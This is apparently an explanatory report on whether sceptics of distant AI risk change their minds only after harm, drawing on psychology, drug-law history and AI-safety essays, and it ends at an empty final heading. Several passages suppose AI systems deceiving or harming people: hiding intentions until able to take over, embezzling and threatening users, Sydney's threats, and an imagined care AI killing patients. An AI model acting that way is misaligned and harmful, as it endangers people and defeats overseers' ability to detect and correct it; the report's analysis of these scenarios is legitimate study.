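# Scepticism about distant AI risks: whether only harm changes minds, and what follows for safety advocacy

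## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Scepticism about distant AI risks is the view that the worst harms people predict from future artificial intelligence (AI), up to human extinction, are very unlikely or not worth acting on now. People who reject this view often explain it by saying that the sceptics have not suffered yet. On this account, sceptics will change their minds when AI hurts them or people like them, and seldom before.

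A plain version of the claim appears in *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The essay's author remembers assuming, on first reading about AI, that "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up". A warning shot here means an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of worse to come. Holly Elmore thinks this hope is misplaced. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she writes that she has lost count of the people, ostensibly on the same side, who say that "we just have to hope for warning shots".

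Many of the people who talk this way belong to one of two overlapping groups. The rationalist community, the network around the internet forum LessWrong, argued for taking AI catastrophe seriously long before chatbots made AI a common topic of conversation. AI safety researchers work in companies, universities and institutes on keeping AI systems under human control. In this report, an advocate is anyone, inside or outside these groups, who tries to persuade the public, experts or governments to act on distant AI risks.

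So the claim is one side's theory about the other side of a dispute, and it flatters those who hold it because it implies that they understood through reasoning what others can learn only from harm. It needs careful checking for that reason, and because it affects what advocates should do. If the claim is true, advocates waste much of their effort by arguing before the harm occurs, and would do better to draft laws for the week after an accident. If it is false, advocates who wait for an accident lose years in which people would have listened.

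### Distant risks and present harms

A distant risk is a serious harm that future AI systems might cause. Examples include a pandemic started by an AI-designed pathogen and an AI system that pursues its own aims and that nobody can switch off. The worst are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends. Present harm is damage that AI is already doing to identifiable people, such as lost work, fraud or harm to a child.

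"Distant" here can mean far off in time or unlikely. The harm lies in the future, though some advocates expect it within a few years. People disagree widely about how likely it is. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, cites sceptics in a forecasting study who put the risk at 0.10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 50% among an audience at Harvard University before they heard a talk on the subject. The two groups answered different questions, but wording alone is unlikely to account for a five-hundredfold gap.

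Lastly, the harm is distant in resemblance, because it looks like nothing anyone has seen. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that tries to predict which incidents would move governments, notes that many people are waiting for more evidence, and attributes this partly to the "large contrast between the harms caused by current and future AI systems". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, adds that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and find nothing in their own lives to connect the danger to. In the paper's test of messages on 1,063 respondents, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best.

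Lack of resemblance challenges the claim more than the other two kinds of distance do. People will treat harm from today's AI as evidence about future AI only if they see a connection between the two. A pensioner who loses savings to a scammer using a cloned voice learns a lot about fraud, but perhaps nothing about whether an AI could escape its makers' control.

### What might change a mind

Harm is one of several things that could bring a sceptic round. A person can suffer harm from AI directly, or see it happen to others, whether in the news or at the next desk. A person can witness a capability demonstration, which is an AI system visibly doing something people thought it unable to do, whether or not anyone gets hurt. And a person can hear an argument, often from somebody they trust. (Argument and messenger are separable in principle. In ordinary life they mostly come as a pair.)

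The strict form of the claim is that sceptics change their minds only when they are harmed themselves. The looser and more common form also counts harm to "people like them", meaning others they identify with. If either form is true, demonstrations and arguments should leave sceptics' views roughly unchanged.

People can change their minds about AI without anyone being harmed. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts how mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them out. The demonstration quickly changed their opinion of the models as tools, but this doesn't tell us whether any of them also came to fear the models.

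The Harvard event is a very clean case of argument changing minds. The audience completed a survey before and after a talk on existential risk from AI and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the risk if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Their confidence in the estimate and the priority they gave the problem also rose. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their views most. But people who attend a book talk about AI and extinction are hardly typical sceptics, as the starting figure of 50% suggests, and a survey around a single event cannot show whether the change lasted.

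The term "warning shot" defines an incident by its effect on the audience. The statement that warning shots change minds is therefore true by definition, because an incident that everybody ignored would not be called a warning shot. A fair test has to start with the incidents themselves, including those of 2026, and count the ones that nobody heeded. Writers also differ over how much a warning shot must achieve. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts one as successful only if effective action follows, which is a much stricter requirement than a change of mind.

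### What changes when a mind changes

Someone who "comes round" on AI risk may have changed in any of four ways. Belief is the judgement that the risk is real, sometimes with a probability attached. Worry is a feeling about the risk. Salience is how much an issue matters to people, compared with other issues, when they vote, donate or act. Policy support is approval of a particular law or rule.

A hypothetical illustrator, Ines, loses half her income when the publisher she works for starts generating its book covers with AI. She begins to worry about AI, and the issue decides her vote, which goes to a candidate who promises a levy on image generators. Her worry, the salience of the issue and her support for a policy have all increased, although the policy would do nothing about a dangerous future system. Her belief that AI could cause human extinction has not risen. If anything, it has fallen,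 because the new covers strike her as bland imitation, and company talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) now sounds to her like advertising.

A year later, Ines's brother, who works in software, explains why some engineers fear losing control of advanced AI. Ines finds the reasoning sound and now puts the odds of disaster at one in twenty, but still worries about the rent and no more about extinction than before. A pollster who asked only whether AI was a concern would have counted Ines as a convert a year early, and an advocate reading the poll would have credited the lost commissions with the change in belief that the brother's argument caused.

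Many real workers now share the fear that came true for Ines. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports for the polling company Gallup that 27% of U.S. workers now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. That figure covers only worry about their own jobs, so it doesn't show whether they expect anything worse from AI later.

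The other combinations also occur in real cases. Even people in AI safety can believe in a risk without feeling much about it. *Please make me care about x-risk*, written by a newcomer to the field, describes a struggle to care about existential risk and attributes it to a general "difficulty caring about huge abstract problems". The public seems to feel more about harms it can picture. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes a study in which respondents clearly distinguished immediate dangers from apocalyptic future ones and were more concerned about the immediate ones.

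Most Americans seem to worry about AI risk without it being salient to them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults in July to name the country's most important problem in their own words, under 1% mentioned the advance of computers or technology, while 28% named the government or poor leadership. A few people with AI in mind may have answered "jobs" instead, but only 1% gave that answer. Willingness to act is also low. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a British trial of 3,467 adults in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 on this measure, the lowest of the AI harms tested.

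People can support a safety policy without worrying about the risk it addresses. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so at least 13% of adults supported the standards without reporting concern about human survival. Distrust is one possible reason, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the parties in a poll by the research centre AP-NORC. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too quickly, but similar shares of both wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

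This is why a headline about "concern over AI" settles so little. Wording matters even when surveys measure the same kind of attitude. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. But many people chose a middle answer when one was available. In one survey 37% did, which left only 9% giving a positive answer. Two polls can be evidence of a change of mind only if they use the same question.

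### Why the claim is hard to test

Even with good measurements, the causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Ines lost commissions to an image generator that also demonstrated what AI can do, and newspaper reports on such losses will probably quote someone warning of worse.

In early August 2026, as AI systems began to prove new theorems, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to discuss what work would remain for humans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026). *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, reports that colleagues had reacted with incredulous stares the year before to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on superintelligence and extinction, but now also ask what they should do. By the mathematician's count, such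 conversations have led about 20 acquaintances to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%.

This case is ambiguous evidence for the claim. The colleagues mostly feared for their jobs, but most of them had not lost one. They anticipated that harm because they had watched AI do their work, so the case also involves a capability demonstration. They also heard the argument from a friend, and the author suspects that the conversations work only because of that personal rapport. But the same author had made the same argument a year earlier and got nowhere, so argument from a trusted person was apparently not enough by itself. The AI results and the fear for jobs both grew in the intervening months, and there is no way to tell from the story which of them helped.

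People who lived through those months also reacted in different ways. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia after the same advances. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future.

The causes may also depend on one another. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if humanity stopped the race to superintelligence after an AI disaster, it would probably be because people had already begun to worry about superintelligence. Historians would credit the disaster, even though years of earlier argument had made the response possible. Both would have been needed, so neither could be singled out as the cause that changed minds.

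People's own accounts of why they came to fear AI cannot settle whether only harm changes minds, because they are given in hindsight. People look back for a turning point and pick the event that makes the best or most respectable story. For example, "I followed the argument" sounds better than "I got frightened about my job". Those who experienced the same event and stayed sceptical seldom write about it. More useful evidence comes from asking the same people the same question before and after an event, and from the uncommon cases in which one possible cause occurs without the others.

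People who argue about this hold four main positions. Some accept the claim that people learn about danger only from harm, and expect minds to change once AI has hurt enough people. Others reply that harm won't persuade sceptics either, since anyone who didn't already fear advanced AI can blame an accident on something else or respond by calling for better AI. A more hopeful group believes that arguments, demonstrations and trusted people can persuade the public and its leaders before serious harm occurs. Many sceptics think that they are right to wait for evidence or to put present harms first, and that the advocates should reconsider.

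## The case that people learn danger only from harm

People who say that sceptics will reconsider only after AI has hurt somebody seldom cite research, but relevant research exists. Psychologists have spent some fifty years studying how people judge dangers they have not experienced, and political scientists have studied why governments so often pass safety laws just after a disaster. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, but it makes the claim much more plausible than it sounds when stated without evidence.

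### Judging by what comes to mind

People rarely have statistics to hand when they judge a danger. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people instead estimate how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency affects how easily people recall examples.

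In one of their experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text contains twice as many words with K third as words that begin with K. But people find it much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 judged the first position more common for most of the letters. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

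Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no precedent to recall, people try to think of a story that leads to it from the present, and consider it nearly impossible if they can't think of a reasonable one. People often react this way to the idea of an AI takeover, asking how a program on a rented server would actually kill anyone. Past harm can also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated recent floods as the upper limit of the loss worth worrying about.

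People also underestimate rapid growth. When Tversky and Kahneman gave 114 school pupils five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, the median guess was 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. The pupils had apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated. If AI's abilities compound in a similar way, people who extrapolate from the harms of the first few years will expect far less harm than later years bring.

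All this supports the weaker claim that people may need an example they can picture, but the example doesn't have to hurt anyone. Tversky and Kahneman remark that many people must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after watching a film about one.

Another explanation for indifference is psychological distance. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, defined it as how far something is from oneself in the here and now, whether in time, in space, socially, or because it is hypothetical. They argued that people think more abstractly about distant things. For example, someone moving house next year thinks about a fresh start, but by the night before is thinking about packing. An AI catastrophe is hypothetical and in the future, so on this theory people would think of it abstractly, and feel little about it, until something made it seem close.

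The evidence for the theory has weakened. In 2026 Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, reported a test of it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. In the original experiment on distance in time, the two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations in how abstractly they described everyday actions; in the repeat, the difference was 0.08. Distance in space and unlikelihood also had effects close to zero. Social distance had an effect opposite to the one predicted, which vanished when the researchers corrected for a flaw in their questionnaire. Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They blame inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions, and report finding an effect of distance in time in a new study.

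Even if the defenders are right, making a danger feel close may not achieve much. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby. Making it seem nearer did not reliably lead them to act. The case that people learn from harm is stronger if it doesn't rely on this theory.

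### Learning the odds from experience

There is stronger evidence on how people learn about rare events. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reported an experiment with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. The experiment used six choices, each between two options and for real money, and each student faced three of them. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, one for each option. Each press was free and showed one random result from that option, and students could press as often as they liked before making their choice for money.

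The two groups therefore faced the same choices and differed only in how they learned the odds. The table gives the share of each group that chose the first option in each row. That option always has the slightly better average result.

| Choice, in points | Rare outcome | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
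| 20% chance of winning 4, or 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Losing 3 for certain, or 10% chance of losing 32 | losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Losing 3 for certain, or 80% chance of losing 4 | losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, or 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the two groups differed in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave too little weight to the rare outcome. The difference was small enough to be due to chance only in the second row.

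The third row most resembles a decision about danger. The students could accept a small certain loss, much like an insurance premium, or risk a loss more than ten times as large. Most of those who read the odds accepted the small loss, while most of those who sampled took the risk. One reason is that the median student pressed the buttons only about 15 times in all, so it was easy to miss the large loss or see it only once.

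The students' choices depended heavily on what they had seen. Twelve of them saw the large loss less often than its odds predicted, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted, seven chose the safe option. This is close to what we would expect from the claim about AI sceptics, except that the sampled losses cost the students nothing, and just seeing the harm was enough to make many of them careful.

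Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argue that they do, since people cannot give weight to an outcome they haven't seen. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than small samples can explain. The dispute hardly matters for an AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen one.

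The results from the students who read the odds fit the claim less well. These students had seen no losses, yet a line of text about a 10% chance made most of them careful. But they had good reason to trust that line, because the experimenters had set the odds. Nobody can look up the odds of an AI catastrophe, and people's estimates differ several-hundredfold. A sceptic who distrusts the people giving those estimates can rely only on experience.

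Experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose each household in a valley has a 1% chance of a ruinous flood each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of escaping for 20 years is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. So about 82% of households will have had no such flood in that time, and if they judge by their own past, they will conclude that the valley is safe. Even after 69 years, about half of all households will have escaped.

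Householders who take twenty years without harm as proof that they face no risk are treating weak evidence as conclusive. Such a run is certain if there is no risk and 82% likely if the risk is 1% a year, so it favours "no risk" by only about 1.2 to 1. A householder who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end up 55% confident that there is no risk.

People also give recent experience extra weight. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. If the householders look back only five years, 95% will find no loss at any given time. Similarly, each day somebody uses a chatbot and nothing terrible happens is one more draw without the rare loss.

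Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used this research to explain why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". Weber, one of the psychologists behind the button experiment, argued that people protect themselves when they feel worried and rarely act on calculation alone. Personal exposure to bad consequences produces worry much more effectively than statistics do. In 2006 few people in most regions had suffered noticeable and serious harm from warming, so few were alarmed. Climate scientists were alarmed because some had watched the Arctic change and all were trained to take statistics seriously. AI safety researchers are in a similar position, since they regularly watch models misbehave in tests.

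Weber's account also predicts that when the rare event comes, people will go from too little concern to more than the odds justify, because they overweight recent events. This is how an accident could change minds within a week after years of argument had failed. Studies of people who have lived through real floods and storms test this better than any button-pressing game. Weber adds in a footnote that the public must connect the event with global warming. Similarly, people must see a connection between an AI accident and future AI before they learn from it.

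Fear also has limits as a motive. People seem to have what Weber calls a finite pool of worry. When Argentine farmers in one study received a bad seasonal forecast, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, though the political risk had not changed. Frightened people also tend to take one precaution and stop. Farmers who were concerned about warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they sold their crops, or lobbied the government, but they rarely did more than one of these. If voters behave the same way, an AI disaster might lead to one new law before they turn to other issues.

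### Why safety laws follow disasters

Governments have limited attention too, and the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain how a problem gets some of it. He saw three things developing more or less separately: problems, proposals that officials and campaigners have prepared, and the political mood. A new law becomes possible when the three come together. Often a problem needs something to draw attention to it, and in 1984 Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that does this.

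*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how Thomas Birkland, one of its four authors, made the idea precise enough to test. He defines the event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time.

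Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will have an effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings draw intense attention in the United States but seldom lead to new laws. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events tend not to be enough, and that governments act as experience accumulates.

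In their view, COVID-19 does not fit the definition because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up gradually worldwide. A slow loss of jobs to AI would probably not fit either, but an AI-run attack that blacked out one city would.

The American drug law of 1938 is a well-documented case. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by the 1930s the existing law, from 1906, was widely known to be obsolete, but people disagreed bitterly about its replacement. According to *Part II*, the Food and Drug Administration's history of the new law, the agency, which enforced the old law, wanted binding standards for food, a ban on false claims about what drugs can cure, powers over cosmetics and medical devices, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising. Journalists and consumer groups took up the cause. A bill then stalled in Congress for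 five years. By 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments, but Congress still did not act.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, that it hoped would appeal to children. The solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counts 105 deaths. A. S. Calhoun, a doctor who had prescribed the medicine, described "days and nights of mental and spiritual agony" in a letter that the FDA later published. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's only offence was calling the product an elixir, a word the law reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

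According to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, mothers of children who had died wrote to President Roosevelt, and women's organisations rallied behind the bill. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* describes how Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, had pressed for stronger regulation for years and used the scandal to argue for it. Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

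Much of what passed was on the FDA's earlier list of requests. The FDA gained powers over cosmetics and devices, and the law banned false claims about cures, though control of drug advertising went to a different agency. But the Act also required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA's summary of those requests does not include this rule, and the FDA credits the public outcry with getting the bill through Congress and reshaping its drug provisions. So the deaths sped up an existing bill and strengthened the part that would have prevented them.

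Congress responded narrowly in 1938, requiring companies to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. It required proof that drugs worked only in October 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. In the FDA's words, 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" that a health bill reached a president only after a medical disaster.

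The episode is good evidence that harm moves legislatures. "Unfortunately, it took a disaster like this to get the senators to vote", Wax told The Scientist. It is weaker evidence that only harm changes minds. Officials, campaigners and many legislators already believed that the old law was inadequate, and there would have been no bill without years of argument. The deaths mainly made the subject too prominent to postpone.

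Cases like this are also easy to collect, because people who study a law look for the disaster that preceded it and overlook disasters that were not followed by a law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises or scandals. The triggers they list include the Bhopal gas leak, but also Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped the food and drug law of 1906 pass. Sinclair's readers learned about the meat trade from a book, but the book described harm to other people, so it fits the looser form of the claim.

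### Waiting for an AI disaster

On forums where advocates discuss AI, they usually make the claim as a general remark about human nature. The effective altruism essayist who once assumed that politicians would take the risk seriously after a warning shot holds that people tend not to act on a known risk until a single event makes it real to them. One of the essayist's examples is a blood test that ended his or her habit of eating pizza several times a week. Another is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, which frightened Americans who had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances. The first was a set of numbers and the second a demonstration of capability, and neither hurt anybody. The essayist therefore believes that a shock can move people to act without harming them, but adds that AI may require something more painful.

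People who accept this draw different conclusions. Some hope for a warning shot, an attitude Holly Elmore complains about. Others want laws ready for the weeks after an accident. A third group fears that no useful accident will come. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant doubted that AI would cause an event that changed the minds of more than half of the sceptics who matter. The AI would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage but not capable enough to take over, and an AI in that narrow range would have good reason to wait.

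Another participant thought the range was wider, and expected AI systems to embezzle money and threaten their users long before they could seize a country. Most people would then see that there was a serious problem. But developers would gradually eliminate these failures, leaving only those of AIs patient enough to hide their intentions. The earlier incidents would serve as a warning only as far as people were willing to generalise from them.

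That willingness matters so much because nobody could learn from the worst outcome, human extinction. The sulfanilamide deaths changed the law because the rest of the country was alive to demand it, and because companies would keep bringing out new drugs, so the new rule could catch the next poisonous one. Extinction would leave no survivors to pass a law and no later disasters for it to prevent. After 20 years, 18% of households in the flooded valley had a disaster to remember, but no living person can ever remember human extinction, however high the annual risk has been and however long people have survived it.

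Weber saw a milder version of this problem in 2006, warning that the lessons of experience "may arrive too late for corrective action" on the climate. Anyone who believes that people learn danger only from harm must therefore rely on smaller AI accidents, and on sceptics seeing them as evidence of the larger danger. People could easily make that kind of inference after 1937, because one untested medicine is much like another, but it is harder to infer from an AI that embezzles that another could end humanity.

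## The case that harm will not persuade sceptics either

Some of the people who worry most about AI doubt that a harmful accident would persuade sceptics any better than argument does. They think people would first have to decide what the accident meant, and then dare to act on it while everyone around them looked calm.

### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the best-known version of this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He points out that fire alarms are poor evidence of fire, and he couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real one. Smoke from under a door is better evidence, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave promptly when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky argues that the alarm makes it acceptable to react, because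 everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

He relies on an experiment that Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire while the room began to fill with smoke. Of those who sat alone, 75% responded. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. When one student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, 10% of the students responded.

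If each student in a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody responded in only three of the eight groups, or 38%, which is roughly what we would expect if each student had a 15% chance of responding. Eight groups is a very small sample, but Yudkowsky, who had read a number of repeats and variations, calls the effect "blatant".

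Calm companions could have this effect because a student takes their calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless, or because the student fears a fire but is ashamed to show it. Yudkowsky thinks shame matters more. He argues that if doubt about the fire were holding people back, they would hesitate even longer over an alarm, which is weaker evidence than smoke. The argument is not conclusive, since people may also obey alarms because schools and employers have drilled them to. If Yudkowsky is right, some apparent sceptics about AI are already half convinced and are waiting until they can say so without embarrassment.

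Most of the essay concerns signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, is close. Yudkowsky predicts that "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Some people had expected that a computer would need progress towards general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, most of them learned instead that chess is easier for computers than they had thought. Yudkowsky thinks this will keep happening, because AI will first achieve the impressive feats whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

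Yudkowsky also collected the conditions that leading AI scientists had set in published articles. They would believe that AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, and when an AI's intelligence impressed them in ways that still felt magical. He objects that all of this would happen only when AGI was practically finished, which would be too late for a warning.

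In the essay, Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure". His example is a country that protects everyone's bank account with a nine-digit number. If thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, he expects the country to respond badly, because a country able to respond well would never have adopted such a system. By the same reasoning, governments that ignored a foreseeable danger from AI will mishandle the accident that reveals it.

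The American drug law of 1938 is an apparent counterexample, since Congress responded well to the sulfanilamide deaths after years of neglect. It arguably falls under an exception Yudkowsky allows for institutions that already do most of the important things right and fail at only one or two steps. In 1937 the United States had a competent agency and a drafted bill, and lacked only the votes. Whether an AI accident would lead to good laws may therefore depend on how much preparation governments have already done.

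Yudkowsky also predicted that, until AGI arrived, people would never be able to discuss it as imminent and act without fear of looking stupid. That now looks too strong. Most adults in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival, and an opinion that common can't be very embarrassing, even though no single event served as the alarm. But those adults don't agree on what to do, and an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense would also have produced agreement on that. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, has disputed the essay's account of why people act.

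### One person's warning, another's minor bug

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern drew this conclusion from reactions to a chatbot that Microsoft released for its search engine Bing early in 2023. The chatbot called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. Some people saw this as a sign of what more capable systems might do. Others saw a bug that engineers could easily patch, and many found it funny, set Sydney's outbursts to music and spread jokes about them.

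The definition of a warning shot is circular, and the sceptic decides what counts as one. A sceptic who promises to worry after a warning shot has therefore promised very little.

Gwern adds that warning shots are bound to look unimpressive, because the term applies only when nothing terrible happened. If soldiers fire a warning shot at a car and kill the people inside, nobody still calls it a warning shot. With AI, the lack of a disaster will usually mean that the system was too weak to do what it tried to do. Gwern compares this to a small child threatening to kill you. Adults can laugh at the threat because children almost always grow up into people who don't kill anyone, but nobody can confidently say the same of chatbots.

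Familiarity then reduces whatever alarm remains. A company patches the fault, a milder version turns up in a later model, and people dismiss it because they have seen it before. Investigators of industrial disasters often find a similar history, which they call the normalisation of deviance. A steel plant that blows up has usually had many smaller failures. Nothing very bad followed any of them, so the staff came to accept them, and they looked like warnings only after the explosion. Gwern sees the same reasoning in people who cite the near misses of the Cold War as proof that nuclear deterrence is safe.

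### Naming the event in advance

Sceptics could escape Gwern's circle by saying beforehand which events would alarm them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that he and many of his academic colleagues did this about twenty years ago. They found it wildly implausible that an AI would take over the world without warning, and said the time to panic would be when the warning signs appeared. They said we would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and see AI solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each.

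Aaronson wrote this on 15 September 2026, a week after OpenAI published its solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He thought the other signs had come true as well. Yet he keeps meeting people who say that of course AI can do these things, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does something else. He calls this a "neverending shell game". He describes his own view as only "the conservative, skeptical position of 2006", updated with the news.

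People who change what evidence would convince them aren't always arguing in bad faith. Yudkowsky's chess example shows that a feat can turn out to need less intelligence than everyone supposed, and it is then reasonable to ask for a harder one. But a sceptic who was reassured by the absence of a sign cannot treat its arrival as irrelevant.

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. The sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI agents will break out of containment in the next decade, and would lower the estimate to 4% if they didn't. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is the estimate after a breakout, then 0.05 = 0.2*x* + 0.8 × 0.04, so *x* is 0.09. To be consistent, the sceptic would have to raise the estimate from 5% to 9% after a breakout, but wouldn't have to be alarmed. This reasoning therefore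 falls well short of justifying the panic Aaronson talks about.

His account is also a recollection. He gives the general drift of what people said, and the colleagues who said "wake me up when that happens" may simply have wanted to change the subject. We would need dated statements from named people to know how many of them moved their conditions. The best-documented case in his post is his own, and he was a sceptic who did change his mind when his conditions came true, without being harmed first. He now believes Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. The signs he lists are mostly capability demonstrations, so we can't infer from his colleagues' refusal to react to them how they would respond to a thousand deaths.

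### Who explains the disaster?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, has considered that case. She asks readers to imagine that an AI controlling intensive care equipment decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them.

In her telling, the news comes out one hospital at a time. One blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. Commentators criticise the state of medical technology, and a bereaved family suspects that someone murdered their relative. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or refuses to believe them. Even those who accept the finding may argue about whether such patients should have been on life support at all. The next time people hear of something similar, they worry less, because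 it is no longer new.

Elmore argues that people experience an event as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. For example, when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she knew enough linguistics and computer science to be shocked, since many linguists had thought that a machine would need built-in rules of grammar to do this. Within months she had left her job in another field to campaign for a pause in AI development. She compares her earlier beliefs to a long row of dominoes that ChatGPT merely tipped over. Someone without those beliefs would have seen ChatGPT as an amusing new website.

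This argument is persuasive about individuals, but perhaps too demanding about whole societies. Few Americans can have had a theory of drug regulation when the sulfanilamide deaths began in 1937. The head of the FDA had one, and he used the scandal to explain it to the public. It may be enough for a few credible people to have an explanation prepared, as long as investigators find the cause while the public is still paying attention. The cause of the sulfanilamide deaths was easy to find because the victims had all swallowed the same medicine. Elmore's imaginary AI kills by many different means, which would make the cause much harder to find.

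One reader replied to Elmore that advocates misunderstand how accidents are useful. In this reader's view, accidents mainly help engineers, who can study exactly what went wrong and stop it from happening again, as investigators do after a plane crash. An accident could therefore make AI safer without persuading any sceptics, but only if engineers are able to try again afterwards.

### What people learn from a lucky escape

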